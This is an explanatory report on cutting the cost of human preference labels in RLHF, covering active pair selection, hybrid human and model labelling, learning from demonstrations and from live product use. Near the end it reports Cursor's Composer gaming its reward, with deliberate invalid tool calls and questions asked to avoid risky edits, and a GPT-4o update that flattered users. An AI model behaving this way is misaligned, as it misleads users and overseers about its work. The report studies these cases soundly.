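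## How far can fewer, better-chosen human labels go?

A team that still wants human judgments can collect fewer of them by choosing which answers people compare. Suppose a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, and a model answers "Positive." and then "Positive sentiment." A choice between those two gives a reward model almost no information. If the answers are "positive" and "Neutral", the choice could give the reward model information it lacks. Researchers call this kind of selection active learning.

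Asghari and colleagues compared offline, batched and online RLHF in simulation, along with a method that chooses which pairs to label. They report that this method cut the number of labels needed tenfold, and that earlier active methods cut it two- to fivefold.

### Four ways to use the same prompts

The team started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google that had been through SFT but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and each could supply one comparison.

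| Method | Answers compared | Models updated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the labelling |
| Batched ("periodic" in the paper) | Two from the latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | Every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of 16 by the current policy | Every 64 choices |

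One update of the information-directed method goes like this:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small reward networks looks at all 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt. For each pair, every network estimates the chance that a rater would choose the first answer.
3. For each prompt, the rater receives the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most.
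4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then each network in the ensemble.
5. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, using the main reward model's scores. It then trains on 64 more prompts without any new labels.

If $p_z$ is the estimate from network $z$, the third step chooses the pair of answers that maximises

$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

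Suppose there were only three networks. If all three predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero. The pair is probably a toss-up, so a label would be close to random. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but at least one network is badly wrong and a label helps to show which. The method therefore looks for pairs that the reward model hasn't learned to predict, which aren't the same as pairs that people find hard to separate. This is useful because a well-trained policy writes many close pairs, and those are the most expensive to label reliably.

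The networks share one large language model and add less than 5% to its parameters, because training a hundred full-sized reward models would take far too much compute. Each network has a part that learns and a random part that stays fixed. The random parts make the networks' estimates differ on unfamiliar answers, and the estimates gradually converge as the networks train on shared data.

### The nudge

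Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues could avoid this by lowering the learning rate or going back to a saved policy, but both gave worse results. What worked better was a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. Leaving aside the penalty that holds the policy near a running average of its past versions, each answer's contribution to the policy update is

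$$\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this answer beats the other one in its pair. If $p$ is 0.8 for the better answer, it is 0.2 for the worse one. Without a nudge, training pushes the first up with a strength of 0.30 and the second down with the same strength. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen here only for illustration, the pushes become 0.35 up and 0.25 down.

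The paper shows the benefit but doesn't explain it. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability raises the probability of other text, which may be worse, as happens with DPO. Lowering the answer's probability less strongly would make that less likely.

The separate reward model also mattered. When the team updated the policy without one, the best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but well short of their online method.

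### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

The information-directed method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. At $3.75 per comparison, that is less than $75,000 instead of $750,000. The offline method drew its pairs at random, but it also used older answers and had only one round of training, so the saving does not come from pair selection alone.

All the labels in this experiment came from a reward model rather than people. The reward model was trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its scores for two answers into the probability that each would be preferred, then chose between them at random according to those probabilities. Its choices between answers with similar scores were therefore inconsistent, as people's are.

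The same reward model also evaluated the policies, on 1,000 prompts kept out of training, so a policy could have gained by exploiting its quirks. The simulator's randomness follows exactly the formula that the trained reward models assume, whereas real labellers also misread instructions, get tired and have different tastes. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator's choices are more complex than anything a 9-billion-parameter model does. That is a fair argument about complexity, but it doesn't address these other differences.

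The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted this curve to each method's win rate against the starting model after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. By these curves, a million information-directed labels would match a billion offline ones. That estimate extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested, and the formula assumes that either method would win every comparison if it had enough labels. If offline training levels off short of that, as work on over-optimisation gives some reason to expect, no number of offline labels would match the information-directed result, and the ratio would be meaningless. If the information-directed method levels off, the saving could be much smaller. A billion comparisons would also cost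 $3.75 billion, which no team would spend. The tenfold figure is a better basis for planning, though it still needs to be tested with human labellers.

### Thirteen days or six years

The simulator answers almost immediately. People don't, and the method can't choose its next 64 pairs until it has learned from the last 64. If a team wants $n$ labels in batches of $m$, and each batch takes a time $\tau$ to come back, the total wait is

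$$T = \frac{n}{m}\,\tau$$

For 20,000 labels in batches of 64, that means about 312 waits. The table leaves out computing time.

| Time for each batch to return | 20,000 labels | 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 26 hours | 54 days |
| 1 hour | 13 days | 1.8 years |
| 1 day | 10 months | 43 years |
| 1 week | 6 years | 300 years |

Vendors normally deliver labels weekly, and at that pace the model would be obsolete long before training finished. Offline labelling avoids this problem. At five minutes each, 200,000 comparisons take about 16,700 hours, so a hundred people working full-time could finish them in a little over four weeks. The information-directed method therefore needs a tenth as many labels but needs them back much faster.

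A team could pay for speed by putting 64 labellers on shift together. Each would judge one pair per batch, and the labelling would take 26 hours in total. If the models needed another five minutes to update after each batch, the labellers would be idle for half their paid time and the price would double to $150,000, still a fifth of the offline price. In practice, each batch would take as long as its slowest labeller, and a live system leaves little time to catch careless work, a problem Ziegler and colleagues ran into.

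Larger batches are the obvious compromise. With weekly delivery, 20 batches of 1,000 would take 20 weeks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches of 50 comparisons because a round for every label is "often infeasible due to labeling latency". Its experiments involved no waiting, since its labels are human choices recorded years earlier in Anthropic's public dataset.

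It is unclear how much of the saving would survive larger batches. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, batches of 25,600 gave better results than offline training but worse than online training. Those batches contained randomly drawn pairs, though, so the results don't show how well an informed choice works when the information is a week old. The team also didn't test late labels. Tang and colleagues found that slightly shuffling the data did no harm, which suggests that a policy might keep training while its labels lag a few updates behind.

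### Choosing pairs that can all go out at once

Some methods avoid the wait because they choose pairs without looking at any labels. In Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, the method, AEPO, has a model write up to 128 answers to a prompt and picks two for labelling. It measures how similar any two answers are in meaning, written $u(y,y')$, and chooses the pair with the highest value of

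$$\bar u(y_1) + \bar u(y_2) - \lambda\,u(y_1,y_2)$$

where $\bar u(y)$ is an answer's average similarity to all the others. The first two terms favour typical answers, on the theory that what a model says most often is usually sound. The last term favours two answers that differ from each other.

Suppose two near-copies each have an average similarity of 0.8 and are 0.95 similar to each other. Another pair has averages of 0.8 and 0.7 and a mutual similarity of 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the near-copies score 0.65 and the second pair scores 0.90, so AEPO sends the second pair for labeling. With $\lambda = 0$, it would send the near-copies instead.

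Jinnai and Honda trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on the chosen pairs. The table shows its win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaFarm prompts, as judged by the Eurus reward model.

| Answers labelled | Relative number of labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random, best of three sampling settings | 1 | 57.9% |
| Two chosen by AEPO, $\lambda = 0$ | 1 | 55.3% |
| Two chosen by AEPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 60.3% |
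| All 128, but for only one prompt in 64 | 1 | 52.9% |
| All 128 | 64 | 67.3% |

AEPO achieves about a quarter of the gain from labelling every answer, and it needs no extra labels. The gain depends on choosing varied answers, because choosing only typical ones did worse than choosing at random. Concentrating the labels on a few prompts did even worse in this test. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, however, labelling eight answers per prompt for a quarter of the prompts worked well.

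All these labels came from a reward model rather than people. The gain over random choice is also modest, and was about one point when measured with a second evaluator, PairRM. But a team could generate the answers, select the pairs and send the whole order to a vendor in one week.

### Does choosing beat chance?

Several earlier methods, like the information-directed one, choose pairs again after each update. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Their method, SEA, keeps an ensemble of reward models, picks one at random and takes whichever of the policy's answers it scores highest. The second answer is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. SEA matched the win rates of ordinary online DPO with a fifth to a half of the labels.

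Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the most uncertain pair, which is close to what Asghari and colleagues do. This produced a better policy than training on two answers the ensemble scored highly, but not as good a policy as SEA's. An uncertain answer can be so poor that learning its exact rank wastes a label. A third version, meant for live products, takes both answers from those the ensemble scores highly so that users don't see bad ones. It gave better answers during training but learned more slowly.

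The labels came from a reward model and, in a second test, from GPT-4o-mini. Again no people took part.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use the policy itself to choose. They ask how a label on each pair would change the policy's parameters, and prefer the pairs that would move it in directions that earlier labels have covered least. If $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' DPO scores, a pair's value is

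$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}$$

The matrix $V$ records the directions of all the pairs chosen so far. Suppose there were only two directions, and earlier pairs had given the first a weight of 10 in $V$ and the second a weight of 1. A new pair pointing in the first direction would score 0.32, and one pointing in the second would score 1. The method updates $V$ after each pick, without waiting for the label, so a batch doesn't fill with near-duplicates. That makes it better suited to slow labellers than a rule that ranks every pair separately. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a similar measure to the training objective to encourage the policy to write unfamiliar answers.

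In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 pairs of responses and chose 50 to label. They used reward models to label them because human labels in every round would have cost too much. Across two tasks and three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, their method of choosing pairs generally earned higher rewards than random choice and two earlier active learning methods.

Another of their experiments raises a problem for reusing chosen labels. They fine-tuned one small Gemma model on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that produced the best win rate for one version produced the worst for the other. They had grouped the comparisons by topic, so this isn't a direct test of active selection. Still, labels chosen to fill one model's gaps may be less useful to the next model than a random sample.

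The clearest negative result is for active preference learning (APL), which SEA and ActiveDPO used as a baseline. APL picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are most unpredictable, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in DPO score. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5 and no human labellers. APL did not consistently improve win rate over randomly chosen pairs, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long.

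APL did sometimes prevent a large loss of general ability. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, some runs collapsed, which lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With APL, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. This loss would not have been visible in the win rates, since a policy could win more than 90% of comparisons under a weak judge while its general abilities got much worse.

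Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for APL's poor results. A large gap in score means the policy is already confident about which answer is better. Early in training the policy is often wrong and the label corrects it, but later it is usually right and the label adds little. If they are right, Oh and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against APL's rule than against methods that look for disagreement.

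A more general worry is that choosing labels carefully may help less with larger models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, APL clearly saved labels with the 1-billion-parameter model but made almost no difference with the 6.9-billion one. Lin and colleagues also observe that selection methods differ less on larger models. SEA kept its advantage at 6.9 billion parameters, and Asghari and colleagues found an advantage for their method at 9 billion, but leading models are far larger, and none of these experiments shows whether the advantages hold at that size.

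### Asking only when the ensemble disagrees

Asghari and colleagues choose among answers but send a question about every prompt, and they list the choice of prompts as future work. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, add that step. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 answers, and each of 20 small reward networks picks its favourite. If $p_j$ is the share of networks that pick answer $j$, their disagreement is

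$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The score is zero when all 20 networks pick the same answer, 0.69 when they split evenly between two, and 3.0 when each picks a different one. In each batch of 128 prompts, AERO finds the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones. It sends the prompts above the cut-off to the costly judge. For each of the rest, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about.

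The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with the number of questions to the judge in brackets.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

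AERO used 30–40% fewer judge queries than SEA and less than half as many as online DPO. Much of this reduction came from the choice of prompts. When Singhal and colleagues chose the same share of prompts at random to send to the judge, the policy did worse for the same number of queries. On Arena-Hard, though, the final 8-billion-parameter policies were hard to tell apart after a correction for style.

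The "costly judge" was a reward model, so this is another result without human labels. The reward model's judgments were also perfectly consistent, unlike the random choices in Asghari and colleagues' simulator. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy and human feedback to future work.

In a check of 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels, 76.4% agreed with the judge. AERO uses these labels to train the policy but never the ensemble, so the ensemble doesn't learn from its own mistakes. It also discards close pairs, where the typical network's predicted chance of one response winning is between about 29% and 71%. That filter helped only a little here, but it might help more with people, who give unreliable answers on close pairs.

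A run with the smallest Llama model took about 27 hours on two processors, compared with 11 hours for online DPO. Paying people $3.75 per judgment to answer the 36,700 avoided questions would have cost about $138,000. The extra computing would cost about $320, even at $10 an hour for each processor.

AERO makes each batch cheaper by asking fewer questions, but it doesn't shorten the wait because the number of batches stays the same. Its runs with the two smaller models each had 500 updates, with an average of about 55 questions per update for Llama and 63 for Qwen. At one hour per batch, that is three weeks of waiting, and at one week per batch it is nearly ten years.

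### Dividing the work between people and a model

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a project at the research institute Ai2 that collected new judgments from crowdworkers on the platform Prolific and from GPT-4 for more than 10,000 comparisons. The team then looked for the best way to divide such comparisons between people and GPT-4.

Testing every division would require training a new reward model each time. The team instead trained a simple statistical model to predict how good a reward model would be from the number of comparisons of each kind that people had labelled. The kinds were based on features such as the prompt's length and how similar the two answers were. The team could then simulate many divisions and keep the one with the best predicted score.

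A reward model trained on comparisons labelled about 37% by people and the rest by GPT-4 scored higher on RewardBench than one trained only on human labels. For 10,000 comparisons, at $3.75 per human label, the human labels would cost about $13,900 instead of $37,500, and the GPT-4 labels would add less than $63. Mixed labels also did better than all-human labels on other existing datasets.

Human labels were most valuable on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons don't need a person, and that very complex ones may be just as hard for people as for a model. If that is right, sending all the most complex comparisons to people would waste some of the budget.

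These savings are partly retrospective, because the team needed both kinds of label to learn how to divide the examples between them. But the division depends on features of the text that a team can measure before labeling, so it can send a vendor the whole human share in one order. A high RewardBench score also doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replace GPT-4 with a very small model trained on part of the human data. They take 30% of a set of human comparisons, use it to train a labeller of 125 or 500 million parameters, and have that model label the other 70%. A larger policy then trains on the new labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by the labeller's confidence:

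$$C = 2p - 1$$

Here $p$ is the probability the labeller gives to the answer it prefers. The weight is 0.9 when $p$ is 95% and 0.1 when $p$ is 55%, so labels that are close to guesses hardly count.

The team compared this with ordinary DPO on all the human labels, using two families of models on Anthropic's conversations and Reddit summaries. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's. The small labeller's version scored higher in seven of eight tests, by between 1.0 and 12.3 points. In the eighth, on Anthropic's full dataset with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, it scored 69.9% and ordinary DPO scored 71.9%.

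This is surprising, because the labellers matched the human choices only 63–69% of the time on Anthropic's data. Confidence weighting explains some of it, since the mistakes are probably mostly on close pairs, which the weighting makes count for little. Other explanations make the result less impressive. Each policy had first learned to imitate the answers that its own labels marked as preferred, so the policies had different starting points. A reward model did the scoring, and its judgements may be closer to another model's than to those of a crowd of people. The team also ran each test only once.

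The advantage shrank with larger policies here too. In a related comparison on Anthropic's, either people or the small model labelled the same 70% of the data. The small model's labels were almost ten points better than the human ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, but less than two points better for a 14-billion-parameter one.

The people who made the choices in these datasets were judging old answers from other models, not the new policy's text. If the method worked equally well on fresh answers, five rounds of 50,000 comparisons would need 15,000 human labels per round and cost about $281,000 in total instead of $937,500. Each round's human labels could arrive in a single delivery. Afzali and colleagues didn't test the method on fresh answers, and a labeller trained on one round's answers could become less accurate on the next, as larger reward models do.

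## Can human writing and everyday use replace paid comparisons?

People also show what they prefer without being paid to compare answers, by writing good answers themselves and by accepting, correcting or complaining about the ones a product gives them. The answers people write can stay useful when the model in training changes, because they didn't come from that model. Users' reactions concern whatever model the product is running that day, so they provide on-policy labels that the developer doesn't have to buy.

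### Letting the human answer win

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use the example answers from SFT a second time, as the winning half of comparisons. In their method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), the model answers the same prompts itself. The dataset's answer $y$ counts as preferred, the model's answer $y'$ counts as rejected, and the model trains on the pairs. It then writes the rejected answers for the next round. The loss is

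$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model that wrote the rejected answers and $\lambda$ does the job of $\beta$ in DPO. The formula is the same as DPO's, except that the reference model moves forward each round.

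In one example, the question was how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The starting model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, which it had probably made up. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and mentioned buses. After one round of SPIN, the model dropped the percentages and described the options in general terms.

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been through SFT on UltraChat, a large set of dialogues, and reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. Over four rounds of training, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains of 2.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. After two rounds, it scored higher than a model trained from the same starting point with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. Further SFT on UltraChat's answers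 added less than a point. Chen and colleagues describe these answers as human, but OpenAI's models generated UltraChat's dialogues, so the experiment shows a small model learning from a stronger model's text.

SPIN's advantage over imitation is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO does almost the same thing as imitation when the current policy writes every rejected answer. Part of the explanation may be that their argument requires the rejected answers to come from the latest version of the policy, whereas SPIN makes two passes over answers it saved at the start of the round.

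SPIN stops learning when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the dataset's. Any given answer is then as likely to appear on the winning side as on the losing side, so the pushes on its probability cancel out. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, this is the only place where training stops. If each round of training were perfect, the next model would satisfy

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

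where $p_{\text{data}}$ is how often the dataset's writers would give that answer. Suppose a question about a drug has two possible answers, and only one mentions a side effect. The writers give that answer 80% of the time and the model 20%. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share rises to 50% after one round, and then to 67%, 74% and 77%. The steps get smaller, as the measured gains did.

### Inferring a reward model from good answers

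SPIN trains the policy directly. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use the same kind of pairs to train a separate reward model. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from the behaviour of someone who is already pursuing it well. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy answers the prompts in the dataset.
2. The reward model learns to score the dataset's answers above the policy's.
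3. The policy trains on new answers of its own, which the reward model scores.

The reward model can score any number of new answers between rounds, so the policy gets feedback on text that the dataset's writers never saw.

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with SPIN on UltraChat. MT-Bench scores a model's conversations out of ten, and RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. SPIN has no separate reward model, so its RewardBench score comes from the policy's own probabilities.

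| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, first round | 6.16 | 43.8% |
| SPIN, second round | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| Separate reward model, first round | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| Separate reward model, second round | 6.60 | 69.8% |

SPIN's second round failed badly here, although it had improved the model in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. The two teams began with different fine-tuned versions of Mistral, so it is unclear which result is more typical. The separate reward model did better on average, but its accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about what guessing would give. UltraChat shows how to be helpful in ordinary conversation but may contain few examples of when to refuse.

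A reward model trained this way could learn to recognise who wrote an answer, the problem that *AIR* found when all of a model's own answers were on one side of the comparison. Zeng and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries is partly reassuring, because the reward model's agreement with human comparisons improved from round to round. The 1-billion-parameter policy also improved. Its win rate against the demonstrator, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 24% to 33%.

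The text came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on human comparisons, so the experiment benefited from existing human comparisons even though it needed no new ones.

### A handful of examples

A few examples may be enough to teach a model one person's taste. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes DITTO, a method in which a user supplies fewer than ten pieces of writing. The model first trains briefly to imitate them, then writes several answers to each of the same prompts. DITTO pairs each answer with the user's text for that prompt and treats the user's text as better, so seven examples with ten answers each produce 70 comparisons.

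In DITTO, each new version of the model writes another set of answers. The method ranks the user's text first, then the latest model's answers, then those of each earlier version in turn. About 70% of the training comparisons pair the user's text with the latest answers, 20% pair it with older answers, and 10% pair newer answers with older ones. The last kind assumes that the model improves every round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually does, but they can't guarantee it.

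Sixteen people took part in a test of DITTO, many of them doctoral students who were used to instructing language models. Each participant wrote four emails as examples and could edit or ignore drafts from GPT-4. They then compared emails on new topics without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's emails, written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, won 68.8% of their comparisons. Emails from a model trained only to imitate the examples won 55.5%, and those from GPT-4 using a participant's own instructions won 46.9%.

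DITTO did better when it generated new answers during training, which required nothing more from the user. In a test on other people's emails and blog posts, it won 70.1% of comparisons this way, and 57.3% when it generated all the answers at the start. GPT-4 judged which text in each comparison sounded more like the author.

One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of answers to test whether comparisons could work as well as four examples. When the ordinary Mistral model wrote the pairs, training on them didn't improve on DITTO. Neither answer sounded much like the researcher, so choosing between them gave little information. Even when the model had first been trained to imitate the examples, 500 comparisons weren't enough to match DITTO. At the earlier rate of $3.75 each, they would cost $1,875, while four emails that take 15 minutes each would cost $45 at the same hourly pay. However,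 the experiment involved only one person, who had helped invent the method.

DITTO reduces a model's general ability. Some of the trained models refused to write programs, and one replied, "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by keeping the personal training in a removable add-on and sending other requests to the original model.

### When the model writes better than people

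All these methods assume that the human-written example is better than the model's answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, labellers almost always preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones, so a method that always marked the human summary as better would have been wrong on nearly every post.

SPIN would then make the model worse. If the model mentions the drug's side effect in 80% of its answers and the dataset's writers do so in 20%, then under the formula above the model's share falls to 50% after one round and 33% after two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the model can become, and suggest looking for a target that changes over time.

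Training on comparisons can sometimes make a model go beyond its examples, as it did with section headings in Geng and colleagues' work. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can do this if the best possible policy is sufficiently better than the examples and training gets close enough to that policy. A developer can't easily check either condition. The differences between a person's answer and a model's also include the person's typos and omissions, which training may exaggerate too.

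Developers of small models can avoid the problem by using a stronger model's text as the example, as in the UltraChat and summary experiments, but a developer whose model is already among the best has no better model to copy. Demonstrations are safest for teaching personal style. If the aim is to sound like a particular person, that person's own emails are the right target however well the model writes.

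### Learning from edits and single ratings

When someone corrects a model's draft, the two versions form a comparison in which the draft is the rejected answer. The draft is on-policy if the product's current model wrote it, and the changes show where the fault was. Participants in the DITTO study changed nearly half of GPT-4's text on average. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, since the user may have liked it or been in a hurry.

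Most products collect something simpler, a thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer. DPO can't use this directly because it needs two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(s_\theta - z)\big] & \text{if the user liked the answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(z - s_\theta)\big] & \text{if the user disliked it} \end{cases}$$

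Here $s_\theta$ is the same score as in DPO, which rises as the answer becomes more likely. The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the model it started from. KTO estimates this divergence roughly from the training batch, without generating new answers. The idea of a reference point comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to one.

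With $\lambda_D = 1$, a liked answer has a loss of 0.50 before training. If $s_\theta$ rises to 1 and $z$ stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.27. If the policy has drifted enough that $z$ is also 1, the loss returns to 0.50. KTO therefore rewards the model for making liked answers more likely without changing everything else.

KTO also gives little weight to ratings that strongly contradict what the model has learned. A liked answer with $s_\theta - z = -5$ affects training less than 3% as much as one with $s_\theta - z = 0$. This is useful if the user pressed the wrong button, but it could also give too little weight to a correct rating that is hard to learn from.

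The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between likes and dislikes. With ten dislikes for every like, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each like 10 to 15 times the weight of a dislike. In one test, they removed up to 90% of the liked answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on all the data. Across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, as judged by GPT-4. When they kept only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which removed 72% of the data, KTO's win rate was 63.1% and DPO's was 60.0%, a gap within the margin of error.

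These experiments mostly used existing comparisons, treating each winner as a liked answer and each loser as a disliked one. They show that a model can learn from single ratings, but not that the ratings people give while using a product are as reliable as a labeller's choices.

In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) used reactions from users of Baidu's search engine, which showed a language model's answer above the search results. They collected about 100,000 records of a query, an answer and users' reactions, including views, clicks, likes and dislikes. Many queries are so rare that the search engine answers them only once, so there are seldom two answers to the same query to compare.

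One of Jiang and colleagues' methods trained a model to predict users' reactions and used it as a reward model. The other gave the policy a target reaction, while a second model classified records as real or as containing the policy's answers. After training, the target could always be set to the most favourable reaction. They report that human raters and GPT-4 both found improvements.

### Cursor's two-hour loop

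The maker of the coding tool Cursor has given the most detailed description of training on live use. Cursor's Tab feature suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (凤凰网, *Cursor更名Grok Build*, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

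In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how they taught the model when to make a suggestion. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

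so the model should speak up only when it expects at least a 25% chance of success. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions that may follow.

The training method estimates how to improve the current policy from users' reactions to that policy's own suggestions, so the team releases each updated model and collects new reactions before updating it again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours, so the labelling is close to strictly on-policy.

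Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Paying $3.75 each for comparisons on one in a thousand of those requests would cost $1.5 million a day.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), but programmers saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

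### Live training of a coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) extended the approach to Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole programming tasks. In each cycle of about five hours, the team turns billions of tokens from everyday use into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if it hasn't got noticeably worse. The team wants on-policy or nearly on-policy data because older data would make over-optimisation more likely. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

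An A/B test measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are small for the amount of engineering involved, but they were measured in real work rather than on a benchmark.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. A coding model reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and the team originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. The team fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until the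 team noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to fool users than to game a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. This is probably true for code that doesn't run, but it is less convincing for faults that take months to appear. Longer tasks will also produce feedback less often.

Live use is only part of Composer's training. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model, and was then trained in a simulation of Cursor. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before, including some that automatic tests can check.

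### The update that flattered people

A programmer who keeps a piece of code is using it, but a user who gives a thumbs up may only have found the answer pleasant to read. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, three days after finishing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

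The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The ratings probably made the model's flattery worse, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they had combined with several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, to weaken the main reward that kept it in check.

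Changes that pass tests separately can still cause problems when combined. Suppose the main reward is one point higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

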